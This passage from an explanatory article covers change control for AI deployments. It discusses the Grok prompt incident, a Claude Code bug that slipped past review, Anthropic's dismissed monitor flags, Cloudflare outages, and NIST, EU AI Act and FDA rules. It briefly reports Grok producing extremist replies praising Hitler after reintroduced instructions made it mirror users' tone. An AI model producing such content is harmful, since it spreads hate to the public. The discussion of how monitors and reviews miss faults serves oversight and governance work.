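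Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. The published prompts let outsiders see that xAI had just told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed old instructions that a separate update had reintroduced, and outsiders learned about those only from the company's apology. Outsiders can fully review prompt changes only if the published prompt includes all the instructions the model receives.

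The mandatory review either didn't cover that update or approved it, and xAI's account doesn't make clear which. If the review covered only direct edits to the prompt, an engineer could have changed Grok's instructions through other code without triggering it. The monitoring team doesn't seem to have worked well either, since the old instructions were live for 16 hours. Grok was answering in public the whole time, though the first extreme replies may have come late in that period.

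xAI would probably have done better with a test that checked the complete text reaching the model, plus a trial on a few extremist posts, since the old instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered.

### Faults that reviewers miss

The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning is the strongest evidence against relying on review. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's staff didn't catch the bug when they used the product themselves. The bug came from how three systems interacted, so it was hard to see in the code of any one of them.

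Anthropic responds that reviewers need more context. When it reran its automated code review on the faulty changes and supplied the related code, Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 didn't, so the company is now giving its review tool access to additional code. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns a single error that people had already located. Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts the model had or how often it flags harmless changes, and people will soon stop paying attention to a tool that raises too many false alarms.

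Automated monitors at Anthropic flagged some faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains models. Human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. Adding another approver may do little if that person also sees mostly harmless alerts.

Cloudflare also relies on AI reviewers, which check all its code against written rules based on lessons from its incidents. One rule forbids the shortcut that made the newer proxy crash in November, except in tests. The company says that enforcing this rule would have led to the code being rejected before it could cause the outage. The rule would probably catch an exact repetition, but written rules are less useful against a fault that nobody has seen before, such as the blank value in February.

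A staged rollout can catch a fault that nobody foresaw or understands, as long as the team notices that something got worse. But it would have caught the Claude Code error only if Anthropic had measured quality separately in sessions that resumed after a break.

### Changes that can't wait

Security teams object that waiting can be dangerous. Attackers may exploit a new weakness within hours, and a new filter can't protect users while it goes through a week of trials.

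Cloudflare replies that instant release is often useful but "rarely necessary". Its December outage supports this more than the company's description suggests. The urgent protection against the React weakness was already being released gradually. The change that caused the outage only turned off a testing tool that no customer used, and it could have waited or been released in stages too.

Some changes do need to be fast. An operator that discovers an open network connection or a leaked key should close it at once. Operators can handle these cases with a short emergency procedure:

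- A named person on duty can restrict access or restore a value that has already worked, without waiting for a second approver.
- The new value goes to one server or a small group first, even if only for a few minutes.
- Someone else reviews the change the next working day, and it expires if nobody confirms it. The expiry has to leave the stricter setting in place if the danger may still exist.

Engineers also need to be able to access the tools that an emergency procedure requires. During both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, the company's own security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practiced using them in April 2026. An intruder could also use these additional ways into the systems.

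A more general objection to full review is the amount of work it takes. Only 2.4% of the changes in ING's records were linked to a serious incident, so most of the work of fully reviewing every edit would go into harmless ones. The help-desk team can reasonably change its reasoning-effort setting after a short test, but it should keep the complete procedure for settings such as web access, readable folders and filter exemptions.

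### What official rules require

NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, comes closest to the procedure above. US federal agencies have to use it, and other organizations may. CM-4, the control on impact analysis, requires an agency to analyze the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. CM-3, which covers change control for systems of moderate or high importance, requires people to review and approve changes, record their decisions, and keep and monitor the records. Agencies also have to test changes to these systems before completing them. An optional addition requires two people to authorize implementing a change.

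Under CM-3, each organization decides which types of change it controls. An agency that lists network rules but forgets system prompts could follow its own change procedure fully and still let one person rewrite an assistant's instructions. The impact analysis should still cover the rewrite, but someone has to recognize it as a change to the system first.

The EU's AI Act is narrower. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes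 on the provider's duties.

The definition doesn't depend on the length of the edit or whether it changes the weights. A complete rewrite of the prompt may not count, but a new threshold can if it makes the system less accurate than the assessment assumed. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety rules.

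The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get changes approved in advance. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new application. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

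| Change | NIST controls, if a US agency runs the system | EU AI Act, once the duties apply | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help-desk assistant's filter threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.2 | Impact analysis; approval if the agency controls this setting | No new assessment, because the assistant isn't high-risk | Not a medical device |
| A new prompt tells the assistant to rate employees' performance for their managers | The same | The assistant becomes high-risk | Not a medical device |
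| A recruitment system's cut-off score moves within a range that the provider assessed | The same | Not a substantial modification | Not a medical device |
| The same score moves far outside that range, and accuracy falls below the required level | The same | Probably a substantial modification | Not a medical device |
| A scan-reading program's alert threshold changes as its authorized plan describes | The same | Depends on whether the EU assessment also planned for it | No new application |
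| The same threshold changes in a way the plan doesn't cover | The same | Possibly a substantial modification | A new application if safety or effectiveness could change significantly |

The FDA's approach suits makers who know in advance which settings they will want to adjust and how they will test the changes. It is less useful for a chatbot whose operator edits the prompt every week in response to complaints, because the FDA needs a plan specific enough to judge.

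Web access ranks second among the help-desk assistant's settings, but turning it on would not trigger the FDA's rules or a new assessment under the AI Act. NIST's controls are voluntary unless the operator is a US agency. These rules therefore leave most review decisions for ordinary workplace assistants to the operator.
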